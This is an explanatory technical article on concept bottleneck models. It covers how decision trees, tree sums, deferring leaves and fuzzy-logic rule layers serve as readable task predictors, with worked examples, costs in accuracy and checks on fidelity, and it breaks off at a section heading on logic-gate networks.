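# Decision trees and logic rules as readable predictors over concepts: what they cost in accuracy and how people can check them

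## Concepts, labels and the predictor between them

A concept bottleneck model is an AI model that classifies an input in two steps. It first estimates which concepts from a fixed list apply to the input, and then computes a label from those estimates alone. Concepts are properties that people have named, such as "striped chest" for a photograph of a bird or "time pressure" for an email that may be a scam. After the first step, a person can check which concepts the model detected. An ordinary neural network is a black box because it goes straight from pixels or words to the label, without producing concept estimates that a person could check.

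*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and present form. Researchers were already recognizing faces and animals through lists of attributes in 2009, but neural networks without concepts soon became more accurate than these methods. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn such a network into a concept model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training term that pulls each unit toward its concept's true value. Work on these models has since multiplied. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

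The model is a composition of two functions. The concept encoder g, a neural network, takes the input x and returns k numbers, one for each concept. The task predictor f takes those k numbers and returns the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). f receives no other information about x, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck".

Suppose the concepts are "red", "yellow" and "round", and the predictor outputs "apple" when a fruit is red and round. Given a photograph of an apple half hidden behind a bowl, the encoder returns 0.9 for red, 0.1 for yellow and 0.3 for round. If the predictor treats values under 0.5 as absent, it classifies the fruit as red but not round and rejects "apple". A person who looks at the three values spots the error and sets "round" to 1. The predictor then returns "apple", with no retraining. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*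 (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same step with a bird whose striped chest the encoder fails to detect. A user switches that concept on, and the species label becomes correct.

Researchers call this an intervention. People can also use it to test hypothetical cases. In an example from *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), changing the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large may turn the prediction from "crow" to "raven". Koh and colleagues caution that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. Swelling may be a good predictor of arthritis without causing it, so correcting the "swelling" value can improve the prediction even though removing the swelling would not cure the patient.

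### What passes between the two parts

The encoder outputs a probability for each concept. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, interpret a value of 0.8 for "red" as an 80% probability that the statement "x is red" is true. A model with soft concepts passes this probability to the task predictor unchanged. A model with hard concepts first converts it to yes or no, usually with a threshold of 0.5. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant that draws the yes or no at random, using the predicted probability. When concepts are mutually exclusive, such as "small", "medium" and "large", Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, set the most probable one to yes and the others to no.

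Soft concepts preserve the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful, but they can also carry information about the label that is unrelated to what the concepts mean. Debot and colleagues use hard concepts throughout their experiments to avoid this problem, called leakage.

A third option replaces the single number with a concept embedding, a vector that stands for the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compute two vectors from the input for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the estimated probability p:

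embedding = p × (vector for present) + (1 − p) × (vector for absent)

A person corrects a concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which leaves only one of the two vectors. But both vectors are computed from the input, so two red apples can have different "red" embeddings, and no single entry of the vector has a meaning that anyone could state. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) proposes avoiding this problem by using the embeddings only to construct a logic rule, which the model then evaluates on plain truth values.

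### Three ways to train the pair

In the original design, each training example consists of an input, its true concept values and its label. Someone has to supply the concept values for training, but not when the model is used later.

In independent training, developers fit the encoder g to predict the true concepts from the inputs and separately fit f to predict the labels from the true concepts. When the two are combined, f receives g's estimates of the concepts, which can include kinds of errors that were not in f's training data.

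Sequential training fits the encoder g first, freezes it, and then fits the predictor f on g's outputs. The predictor can therefore adapt to concepts that the encoder detects poorly.

Joint training fits the concept predictor and the label predictor together by minimizing the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a black box whose "concepts" may no longer match their names. As λ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training.

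The choice matters especially for trees. Joint training uses gradients to make small adjustments to numerical weights, but Debot and colleagues point out that an ordinary decision tree is not differentiable. Ragkousis and Parbhoo wanted a tree on top of a jointly trained encoder, so they trained the encoder together with a linear layer and fitted the tree afterwards.

### Readable functions and readable inputs

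Named concepts show a person what goes into f, but not what f does with it. In the knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, a three-layer neural network grades the severity of arthritis from ten clinical measurements, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. A radiologist can check all ten values without knowing how the network combined them. Debot and colleagues observe that developers often keep the task predictor a black box like this for the sake of accuracy.

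Of the 108 models that Knab and colleagues tabulate, 71 have a linear task predictor, 17 a small neural network and only 6 a symbolic one, the category that includes logic rules (one model is counted in both of the first two categories). A linear predictor gives every concept a weight for every label and adds up the weighted values, so most of these models appear readable, though the linear category includes some odd cases. Among them are Koh and colleagues, whose bird model was linear but whose x-ray model was not, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, whose linear layer operates on embeddings, so that its weights apply to vector entries without names.

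In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) distinguish between a model having a readable function and having readable inputs. A model has a readable function (which they call functional interpretability) if a person can understand how it maps its intermediate values to the label. Linear layers, logic rules and small decision trees are the standard examples, though Debot and Marra acknowledge that the judgment depends on the reader. A model has readable inputs (representation interpretability) if its predictions derive only from values that have a human meaning. A model can have either property without the other.

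Suppose a model's task predictor is a linear layer over the concepts and one additional, unnamed neuron, and training has encoded the answer in that neuron. The layer puts all its weight on the neuron and copies the answer out. This function is very easy to read, but the explanation is worthless because nobody knows what the neuron responds to. The neuron is a side channel, a route by which information other than the concepts reaches the predictor. In a second model, the neuron holds a constant and carries no information, but a neural network processes the concepts instead of a linear layer. Every prediction now depends on named concepts, but how the network gets from them to the label is opaque.

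Trees and rules make the function from concepts to labels readable, but they don't by themselves fix problems with its inputs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) lists the two ways the inputs can go wrong: information can bypass the concept values, or the values can carry extra information.

### Rules, paths and how much of the model they expose

The smallest unit of a rule is the literal, which is a concept or its negation, such as "round" or "not round". A conjunctive rule joins literals with "and", and is true when all of them are true. "Yellow and not round" is a conjunctive rule for bananas. Debot and colleagues write such a rule by giving each concept one of three roles: positive if it must be present, negative if it must be absent, and irrelevant if it may be either. With the concepts in the order red, yellow, round, the banana rule is irrelevant,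 positive, negative. Three concepts allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. The 112 concepts that researchers commonly use for birds allow more than 10^53, so a learning method cannot try them all and must search for good ones.

Negative literals can mislead readers. Knab and colleagues note that a concept value near zero may mean weak evidence that the concept is present, evidence that it is absent, or no information at all. A rule that contains "not round" reads as if there were evidence that roundness is absent, even when the encoder's value reflects one of the other two.

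A decision tree tests one concept at a time. An input starts at the root, follows a branch according to the result of each test, and stops at a leaf, which holds a label. The sequence of tests and results is called a decision path. The path "Yellow? Yes. Round? No." leads to "banana" and states the same condition as the rule above. Ragkousis and Parbhoo accordingly split a tree into its paths, one for each leaf, and study them separately.

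One path explains one prediction, which is local readability. The full set of paths, or the full list of rules, shows what the predictor does on every combination of concepts, which is global readability. Even a neural task predictor offers some local readability, since a person can change a concept and see how the label responds. But only global readability lets someone establish before the model is used that it will never answer "apple" when "blue" is present, an example requirement from Debot and colleagues. Global readability here covers all of f but not the encoder g, which remains a neural network and is no easier to understand when the tree is small.

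### Two questions and the data for them

The accuracy gap between a black box and a tree over concepts has two parts. The first, the loss from the concepts, is the gap between the black box and a neural task predictor that sees only the concepts. It depends largely on concept completeness, the degree to which the true concept values determine the label. For example, if apples and tomatoes are both red and round, no predictor limited to those two concepts can separate them. The second, the loss from the rule form, is the further gap between that neural predictor and a tree or rule set over the same concepts, and only this part results from making f readable.

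Apart from accuracy, three problems can keep people from trusting and checking the rules. A printed rule may differ from the computation that produced the label; fidelity measures how often the two give the same label. A faithful rule may still rest on concept values that do not mean what the concept names suggest. And a rule can be faithful and well grounded but too long for anyone to use.

Most of the evidence on both questions comes from a handful of datasets:

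- CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues use 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and give all birds of a species the same values by majority vote.
- CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with 40 attributes each. Debot and colleagues take three of these (wavy hair, black hair, male) as labels and draw their concepts from the others.
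- CEBaB contains short restaurant reviews, which Abraham and D'Oosterlinck (2022), in *CEBaB*, labeled for overall sentiment and for four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), annotators expanded 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts by editing one aspect at a time, and each aspect can be positive, negative or unknown.
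- MNIST-addition shows two handwritten digits and asks for their sum. The concepts are the digits, so the correct rules are known in advance.
- Morpho-MNIST describes handwritten digits by thickness, area, length, width, height and slant. Ragkousis and Parbhoo sort each measurement into small, medium or large and predict the digit.
- MIMIC contains hospital records, without patients' names, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Ragkousis and Parbhoo predict whether intensive-care patients recover or die, from six scores of organ failure at three levels of severity.

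MIMIC exists in several editions, and results on one do not carry over directly to another. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the older MIMIC-II. Ragkousis and Parbhoo describe their data as MIMIC-IV but label their results "MIMIC-III". Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) present MIMIC-IV in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database, reports that the current release of MIMIC-IV covers about 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays.

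## How a decision tree maps concepts to a label

A program learns a decision tree from a table in which each row lists one training case's concept values and label. A yes-or-no concept can divide a group of cases in only one way, so the program just has to choose which concept to test at each point in the tree.

### Growing a tree one test at a time

Programs usually build decision trees greedily, picking the test that looks best for the current group of cases and never revisiting the choice. Such methods go back to 1963, and the best known is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. If all the cases in a group have the same label, or the tree has reached its size limit, the program makes a leaf and gives it the group's most common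 label. Otherwise it tries every concept, divides the group by the best one, and repeats the procedure on both subgroups.

Choosing the "best" concept requires a measure of how mixed a group is. One common measure is entropy. If a share p of the group has a given label, that label contributes −p × log₂ p, and the entropy is the sum over all labels. A group with only one label has an entropy of 0 bits, an even mix of two labels has 1 bit, and a 3:1 mix has 0.811 bits. The information gain of a split is the drop in entropy it produces, with each subgroup weighted by its size:

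gain = H(group) − [(n₁/n) × H(subgroup 1) + (n₂/n) × H(subgroup 2)]

Suppose the training cases are four apples and four bananas, and the only concepts are "yellow" and "spotted". One apple and three bananas are yellow. Two bananas, one yellow and one brown, are spotted. Before any split, the entropy is 1 bit.

| Concept tested | Apples:bananas if present | Apples:bananas if absent | Entropy after the split | Gain | Errors left |
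|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 1:3 | 3:1 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 2 |
| spotted | 0:2 | 4:2 | 0.689 | 0.311 | 2 |

The program tests "spotted" first. Counting errors would not separate the two concepts, since each leaves two fruits with the wrong label. Entropy favors "spotted" because it produces a group that needs no further splitting. Van der Linden and colleagues note that greedy methods depend on curved measures like entropy, even when the goal is accuracy. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) argues that entropy is a sensible substitute because a leaf's entropy is never lower than the error rate of its majority label, so reducing entropy also limits the errors. CART's traditional measure, Gini impurity, is one minus the sum of the squared label shares. It also favors "spotted" here, which reduces impurity by 0.167, compared with 0.125 for the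 other concept.

Six unspotted fruits remain, four apples and two bananas. Testing "yellow" separates three apples from a group of one yellow apple and two yellow bananas, and no concepts are left to test. The finished tree gets seven of the eight fruits right. No other tree using these concepts could do better, because the yellow apple has the same concept values as two of the bananas. The error comes from the choice of concepts, and adding "round" to the list would remove it.

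With more concepts, a program can keep splitting until the tree fits chance patterns in the training data. Developers can stop it early by setting a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases per leaf, or they can let the tree grow and then prune it. CART's cost-complexity pruning adds a penalty γ to the error rate for every leaf and removes splits that don't lower the error rate by more than the penalty they add. In the fruit tree, the "yellow" test adds one leaf and lowers the error rate from 2/8 to 1/8, so pruning keeps it as long as γ is below 0.125.

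### One rule for each leaf

The fruit tree has three leaves, and the path to each is a conjunctive rule:

- spotted → banana
- not spotted and yellow → banana
- not spotted and not yellow → apple

Every fruit satisfies exactly one of these rules, so the rules never contradict each other or leave a fruit without a label. Both problems can occur when a program learns the rules for each label separately. The rules also have perfect fidelity to the tree, because following them is the same computation as running it.

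These rules can still be longer than necessary. Together, the two banana rules mean "spotted or yellow". The second rule includes the literal "not spotted" only because the tree tested "spotted" first, and a yellow banana would get the same label with or without spots. A reader who takes every literal on a path as a reason for the label will sometimes be wrong.

### Searching for the best small tree

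Greedy growing fails when concepts matter only in combination. Suppose the label is "yes" exactly when two concepts are both present or both absent, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree that tests both concepts is always right, but testing either one alone leaves each branch half "yes" and half "no". The gain is therefore zero, and the program may pick irrelevant concepts instead.

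Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) objects that he was grading CART, which splits and prunes by rules of thumb and doesn't optimize an objective for the whole tree. There may be an accurate, readable tree that CART doesn't find.

Exact search looks for the best tree directly. *Branches* (Chaouki, Read and Bifet, 2024) defines this as the tree with the highest accuracy minus a fixed penalty per split. For yes-or-no concepts, this is equivalent to minimizing the error rate plus γ times the number of leaves, which CART also uses for pruning. But CART only considers trees it can get by cutting back the one it has grown, while exact search covers all possible trees.

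Building every possible tree would take far too long, so the search uses shortcuts. After a test divides the cases, the best subtree on one side doesn't depend on the other, so the program can solve the two separately. It can also reuse results. Because "yellow, then not spotted" and "not spotted, then yellow" select the same cases, the program needs to find their best subtree only once. Finally, it can rule out some splits without trying them. Any further split of a group adds a penalty of at least γ, and at best it removes all of the group's errors. With 1,000 training cases and γ = 0.01, a group with ten or fewer errors is therefore not worth splitting, whatever the concepts are.

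The Branches algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the best score possible for each group of examples. It repeatedly follows the most promising path down from the root, tries splitting the group at its end on each unused concept, and uses the results to update the estimates back up the path. Once the estimates rule out any better tree, the current tree is proven to be the best.

Earlier programs differ mainly in search order. DL8 (2007) and its successors DL8.5, MurTree and STreeD finish one part of the tree before starting another, which saves memory but requires a depth limit. OSDT (2019) and GOSDT (2020) search the most promising part first, as Branches does. On a small artificial test problem, MONK-1, Chaouki and colleagues found that Branches reached the best tree in 146 iterations and 0.05 seconds, while GOSDT took 83,928 iterations and about 3 seconds.

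Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset. Chaouki and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of group evaluations Branches needs. For 20 yes-or-no features, the limit is around a million at a penalty of 0.1 per split and ten billion at 0.01, where larger trees become worthwhile. In their tests on a dataset of mushrooms, Branches found the best tree, with three splits and 98.5% accuracy, but hit the five-minute time limit before proving it was the best. STreeD finished in 10.8 seconds thanks to a special routine for subtrees of depth two. Schwartz and colleagues ran an extended version of Branches on the mushroom data with up to 28 gigabytes of memory, which was not enough. Their version of the dataset has 112 yes-or-no features, which is also the number of concepts commonly used for CUB. They used CART for CUB.

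The main benefit of exact search is a smaller tree, so it is most useful to someone who intends to read the whole tree. Across 109 real datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were on average both smaller and more accurate than greedy ones. When they removed the depth limit and added training data, the greedy trees matched and sometimes exceeded the optimal trees' accuracy, but they were always larger.

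Exact and greedy search can also be combined. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, search thoroughly near the root and switch to greedy growing near the leaves. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster than full exact search, with a negligible loss in performance. Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, compared 18 search orders within one program and still describe realistic dataset sizes and depths as a central challenge.

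### When the concepts are predictions

If developers train the tree independently, on the true yes-or-no concept values, its rules keep their plain meaning. But if the encoder gets a value near the root wrong, the case goes down the wrong branch, and no later test can return it to the right one. Schwartz and colleagues add that a path can misdescribe a bird even when the tree predicts the right species.

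The alternative is to fit the tree on the encoder's probabilities. Each concept then has many possible splits, one between each pair of neighboring values in the training data, and the program chooses a threshold along with the concept. The test "solid breast pattern?" becomes "probability of a solid breast pattern above 0.7?". The same concept can also appear twice on one path with different thresholds, which would be pointless with yes-or-no values.

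Ragkousis and Parbhoo found the 0.7 split while separating two woodpecker species that their yes-or-no concepts could not distinguish. Their tree uses probabilities only in such cases. For most Red-headed Woodpeckers, the encoder assigns a probability above 0.7 to a solid breast pattern, and for Red-bellied Woodpeckers it assigns a lower one. They suggest this is because the first species has a plain white breast, while the second often shows orange dots. The split makes sense, but it tests the encoder's probability rather than whether the breast is solid, and the explanation came from people looking at photographs afterwards.

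Thresholds like this are meaningful only if the probabilities are accurate. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo first calibrate the encoder, adjusting its outputs so that a concept estimated at 70% is present in about 70% of such cases. They skip this step for jointly trained encoders, whose outputs are shaped to help predict the label and don't measure confidence.

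A tree fitted on true values is also hard to compare with one fitted on probabilities. Ragkousis and Parbhoo show two such trees for handwritten digits side by side. Even when two trees test the same concept at the root, different thresholds can send different digits down each branch, and the rest of the tree may then differ too.

### Imitating a neural predictor with a sum of small trees

A single tree is an awkward way to represent a score that sums separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a neural network adds one point to an email's "scam" score for time pressure, and another point if the sender is unknown and the email requests a payment. A tree that starts with "time pressure" needs the other two tests under both branches, for a total of five tests. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses a function of this form to motivate FIGS, a method that builds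 several small trees and adds their outputs. FIGS needs only three tests for this function.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply FIGS to the task predictor of a concept bottleneck model. Their method, FIGS-BD (for "binary distillation"), trains the trees to imitate an existing predictor, which can be a neural network or a linear model:

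1. Run the trained model on the training cases and record the score that its task predictor gives to every label. The scores show how close the other labels came, which the winning label alone does not.
2. Convert the estimated concepts to yes or no.
3. Start with no trees, so that the error to be explained is the full score.
4. Find the best split for every leaf of every existing tree, and the best split for starting a new tree. Make only the one that reduces the squared error most.
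5. Subtract what the trees now explain from the scores, and repeat step 4 on the remainder until the trees reach a preset limit on splits.

The scam score illustrates the choice in step 4. If all eight combinations of the three concepts are equally common, testing "time pressure" reduces the total squared error by 2, more than testing either of the other concepts, so the program uses that test for the first tree. The remaining error depends only on the other two concepts. Testing "unknown sender" within one leaf of the first tree would reduce the error by 0.25, since only half of the combinations reach that leaf. Testing it in a new tree reduces the error by 0.5, so the program starts a new tree. Adding "payment request" below "unknown sender" then removes the remaining error.

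To classify a new case, the model runs it through every tree, adds up the scores at the leaves it reaches, and picks the label with the highest total. Shen and colleagues try using the trees to replace the original predictor, which makes fidelity perfect because the trees are then the model, and also to approximate a predictor that stays in place.

Shen and colleagues also use the trees to choose which concepts a person should check first. For a given input, each tree adds a score to every label, based on at most three concepts. A tree can affect which label wins only if it adds more to some labels than to others. They therefore rank the trees by how much the size of their contributions varies across labels, and show the person the concepts on the path through the top-ranked tree. But this ranking ignores the sign of each contribution. With two labels, a tree that adds 2 to one and subtracts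 2 from the other has zero variance and ranks last, even though it could easily decide the outcome.

In one example from Shen and colleagues, a restaurant reviewer praises the food and service but wishes the music had been quieter. The true rating is 4 stars, but a linear predictor gave it 5. The trees flagged three concepts for checking: customer expectations, overall satisfaction and service quality. The review doesn't mention customer expectations, and correcting that one concept brought the rating down to 4. None of the other ways they tried of choosing concepts to check led to the right rating.

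They tested the approach more widely on CUB, using the dataset's own labels instead of a human checker to correct concepts. The sum of trees started out less accurate than the linear predictor it imitated but became more accurate after three groups of concepts were corrected. On a version of CUB with changed photo backgrounds, one group was enough. Part of this advantage arises because the trees receive each correction as a clean yes or no, while the linear predictor receives a typical high or low value from the training data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that substituting this typical value can make a prediction worse even when the original concept estimate was right.

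### Leaves that defer to a black box

Some groups still contain cases with different labels, however carefully a program chooses its tests. In the trees of Schwartz and colleagues, each leaf either gives a label or defers to a black box. Deferring opens a side channel around the concepts, but readers can easily see from the path which cases go to the black box. All other cases get their label from the concepts alone.

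Their trees minimize

error rate + λ × share of cases deferred

where the error rate covers the tree and the black box together, and λ is the price of giving up a readable prediction. They also charge a small penalty per leaf to keep the tree small. Once the tree's shape is fixed, each leaf can be settled separately. It should defer when

black-box errors + λ × cases in the leaf < errors of the majority label

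Suppose a leaf has 40 training cases, and the majority label is wrong on 12 of them and the black box on 4. At λ = 0.1, deferring to the black box gives a loss of 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8, which is less than 12, so the leaf defers. At λ = 0.25, the loss is 4 + 0.25 × 40 = 14, so the leaf keeps its own label. The break-even point is λ = 0.2, because the black box makes 8 fewer errors in 40 cases. So λ is the number of errors per case that the black box must avoid before a developer will accept an unreadable prediction.

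Schwartz and colleagues compare three ways of training such trees. They differ in how early the black box comes into play:

- CART-and-convert grows and prunes an ordinary tree, and only then applies the rule above to its leaves. It works with standard CART software.
- PI-CART takes the black box into account when choosing each split. Its version of entropy allows for deferring, so it favors splits that separate cases where the black box is informative from cases where it isn't. It takes no more computation than CART.
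- PI-Branches extends exact search. It scores each possible leaf by the cheaper of the two options, and therefore finds the best tree for the whole objective if it has enough time and memory to finish.

CART-and-convert was meant as a simple baseline, but on 15 ordinary datasets, such as medical and credit records, the methods' average accuracies across different levels of deferring were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Schwartz and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the other methods can gain when the black box is about equally reliable everywhere.

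To show when the difference matters, they built a dataset where the black box is always right if a certain feature is present and guesses at random if it is absent. The feature alone carries no information about the label, so testing it does not improve ordinary CART's split score. PI-CART and PI-Branches do test it, and they clearly outperformed CART-and-convert. Exact search also did best on the MONK problems, where single features carry little information about the label, as in the two-concept example above.

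Instead of setting a penalty for deferring, a developer may prefer to set a limit, such as deferring at most 30% of cases. Choosing which leaves to defer then becomes a packing problem, because each leaf uses up part of the 30% and prevents some errors. The program looks for the combination that prevents the most errors within the limit. Schwartz and colleagues found that this improved their overall score by less than 0.3 points compared with setting a penalty.

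### Path length and tree size

For CUB, Schwartz and colleagues used CART-and-convert to build a tree with a maximum depth of eight tests. It matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with a neural task predictor while deferring 43% of the birds. The path for one Belted Kingfisher records, in that order, a black bill, black upperparts, no black breast, no "all-purpose" bill shape, a gray back, no gray forehead and a dagger-shaped bill, and it ends at a leaf that defers. Anyone can check these answers against the photograph. A Green Kingfisher has the same first four answers but no gray back, and the tree labels it correctly without deferring.

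A whole tree is harder to read than a single path. Each additional level lengthens a path by one test but can double the number of leaves. Seven levels allow only 128 leaves, so a tree with a leaf for each of 200 species needs at least eight levels, which allow up to 256. A full eight-level tree, written out as rules, has 256 rules of eight literals each, or 2,048 literals. Each rule is easy to read, but few people could take in the whole list, let alone notice that one of the rules was wrong.

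Using several smaller trees doesn't solve this. The FIGS-BD model for CUB has 200 splits in 30 trees, each at most three levels deep. Each tree is easy to read, but a single prediction adds up the results of 30 paths, with up to 90 tests in total. The trees have 230 leaves altogether, and each leaf holds a score for each of the 200 species. That makes 46,000 numbers, about twice as many as the 22,400 weights of a linear predictor over the same 112 concepts.

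People use small trees in practice. Tan and colleagues note that more than 90% of the clinical decision aids on MDCalc, a popular medical website, take the form of a decision tree. But trees fitted to data grow quickly when developers allow it. On handwritten digits, Ragkousis and Parbhoo lowered the minimum number of cases per leaf from 150 to 20 and then to 5, and their tree grew from 147 nodes to 795 and then to 2,455. The last step improved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

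## How logic layers learn and apply rules

Like a decision tree, a Boolean rule such as "yellow and not round" is a problem for joint training because it has no useful gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's error changes when one of its numbers changes slightly. The rule is either true or false, and a slight change in the evidence for "yellow" almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

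To get around this, some researchers train an ordinary neural network on the concepts and extract rules from it afterwards. Others replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic that has useful gradients, so that training can adjust the rules themselves.

### Arithmetic for "and", "or" and "not"

Fuzzy logic allows any truth value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). "Not a" becomes 1 − a. There are several versions of "and" and "or", and van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compare many of them. Three are common:

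| Version | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b |
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | a + b, or 1 if that is more than 1 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1. In each version the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and raising an input never lowers the result. The formula for "or" follows from the formula for "and", because "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)".

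The versions of fuzzy logic give different results for values between 0 and 1. *CLMN* (Yang, 2025) uses the example rule "(not red and round) or crisp" for an apple that is 0.4 red, 1 round and 0.7 crisp. The product version gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the part in brackets and 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.88 for the whole rule. The Gödel version gives 0.7 for the whole rule, and the Łukasiewicz version gives 1.

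The choice of "and" also affects learning. In the Gödel version, 0.3 and 0.8 combine to 0.3, and raising the 0.8 to 0.9 makes no difference. Training therefore adjusts only the smaller value, a problem that *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) calls "single-passing". The Łukasiewicz "and" can block learning because it stays at 0 while a and b total less than 1. The product passes a gradient to both values unless one is exactly 0. *logLTN* (2023) credits van Krieken and colleagues with showing that product operators suit this kind of training best.

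A drawback of products is that they shrink as rules get longer. If twenty literals each have a truth value of 0.95, their product is 0.36, while the Gödel version gives 0.95.

None of the versions keeps all the laws of ordinary logic. If "yellow" is 0.8, the product version gives 0.64 for "yellow and yellow", which should still be 0.8. The Gödel version gives 0.8, but it gives 0.2 for "yellow and not yellow", which should be 0. So if a reader rewrites a formula in a shorter, logically equivalent form, the number the model computes from it can change. In their experiments, van Krieken and colleagues got the largest improvements from combinations of operators that no longer satisfied the usual laws.

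### Extracting rules from a trained network

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) uses networks that compute labels from concept values between 0 and 1 with ordinary neural network arithmetic. Training pushes these networks to rely on few concepts. To extract rules, a program runs the network on a set of examples, converts every concept value and output to yes or no with a threshold of 0.5, and lists the results in a truth table. Each row with the output "yes" becomes a rule whose conditions are joined with "and", and the program joins the rules for a label with "or".

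Suppose a network has learned to answer "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, a and b, is present. An input with the values 0.2 and 0.7 gives the row "no, yes" and the rule "b and not a". Another input, with 0.6 and 0.3, gives the rule "a and not b". Joined with "or", the two rules describe the whole function.

With 112 bird concepts, this procedure would produce rules of 112 literals each. The main task is therefore to choose a few concepts for each label, and *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* introduces a special first layer that does so during training. It works separately for each label:

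1. Add up the absolute values of all the weights that lead from a concept into the network. The result, γ, is a rough measure of how much the network uses that concept.
2. Convert these totals into shares that add up to 1. The share of concept j is exp(γⱼ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all concepts. The "temperature" τ is a setting that developers choose, and a low τ gives most of the total to the leading concepts.
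3. Divide every share by the largest one, so that the most important concept scores 1.
4. Multiply each concept's value by its score before passing it on to the rest of the network.

Training minimizes the label error plus a multiple of the entropy of the shares, which pushes the network to rely on few concepts. A more common penalty, on the size of the weights, did not sufficiently suppress concepts unrelated to the label in the paper's tests.

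Suppose that for "banana" the totals are 3 for yellow, 2.7 for round and 1 for soft, and τ is 1. The shares are 0.53, 0.39 and 0.07, and the scores are 1, 0.74 and 0.14. The truth table includes only concepts that score at least 0.5, so it leaves out "soft". Lowering τ to 0.3 with the same weights would reduce the score for "round" to 0.37, and the rule for bananas could then mention only "yellow".

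With yellow and round selected, the truth table for 100 training fruits might look like this:

| Yellow | Round | Network's output | Fruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | banana | 40 |
| yes | yes | not banana | 25 |
| no | no | banana | 3 |
| no | yes | not banana | 32 |

The two "banana" rows give the formula "(yellow and not round) or (not yellow and not round)", which simplifies to "not round". But the program that builds the formula may not use every row. It starts with the row that covers the most examples, then adds the others in order as long as they make the formula more accurate on a separate set of examples. If the row for the three brown bananas doesn't improve accuracy, the program stops at "yellow and not round". The network still classifies brown bananas as bananas, but the printed rule excludes them.

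In this design, the network computes the labels and the formula only describes it. The two can differ because of rare rows. They can also differ because of thresholds. A fruit that is 0.55 yellow and 0.45 round shares a row with one that is 0.95 yellow and 0.05 round, although the network may give them different labels. The concept "soft" is missing from the table but still reaches the network at 14% of its value. A combination of concepts that never occurs in the examples has no row, so the formula labels it "not banana" whatever the network would output. Ciravegna and colleagues write that rules extracted from a network of this kind match its predictions perfectly, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to measure the formula's fidelity to the network.

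Ciravegna and colleagues also show how the way of limiting concepts changes what a reader gets. They compare three types of network:

- The ψ network allows each unit only a handful of incoming connections, typically two to nine. A program can write a rule for every unit and combine them, so the entire network is readable, but the restriction makes it hard to train and inaccurate on complex tasks.
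- The μ network removes unimportant concepts halfway through training and leaves the rest of the network unrestricted. It learns almost as well as an ordinary network. Its rules describe the network as a whole, and its inner units have no readable meaning.
- The ReLU network removes nothing. For any single input, this type of network behaves like a linear function, and a program uses that function's weights to pick the concepts for the rule. Accuracy does not suffer, but two examples of the same label can get very different rules.

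Developers can also train a Logic Explained Network to imitate a black box, using the black box's outputs as targets instead of the true labels. Errors can then enter in two places, because the network may not match the black box and the formula may not match the network.

The training error also determines what kind of rule the network learns. If the error penalizes only low outputs for bananas, the rule is a condition that bananas should meet, though other fruits may meet it too. If it penalizes only high outputs for other fruits, the rule is a condition that should guarantee a banana but may miss some bananas. Ciravegna and colleagues penalize both in their experiments, so they write their rules as full definitions, with "if and only if".

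### Networks made of logic gates

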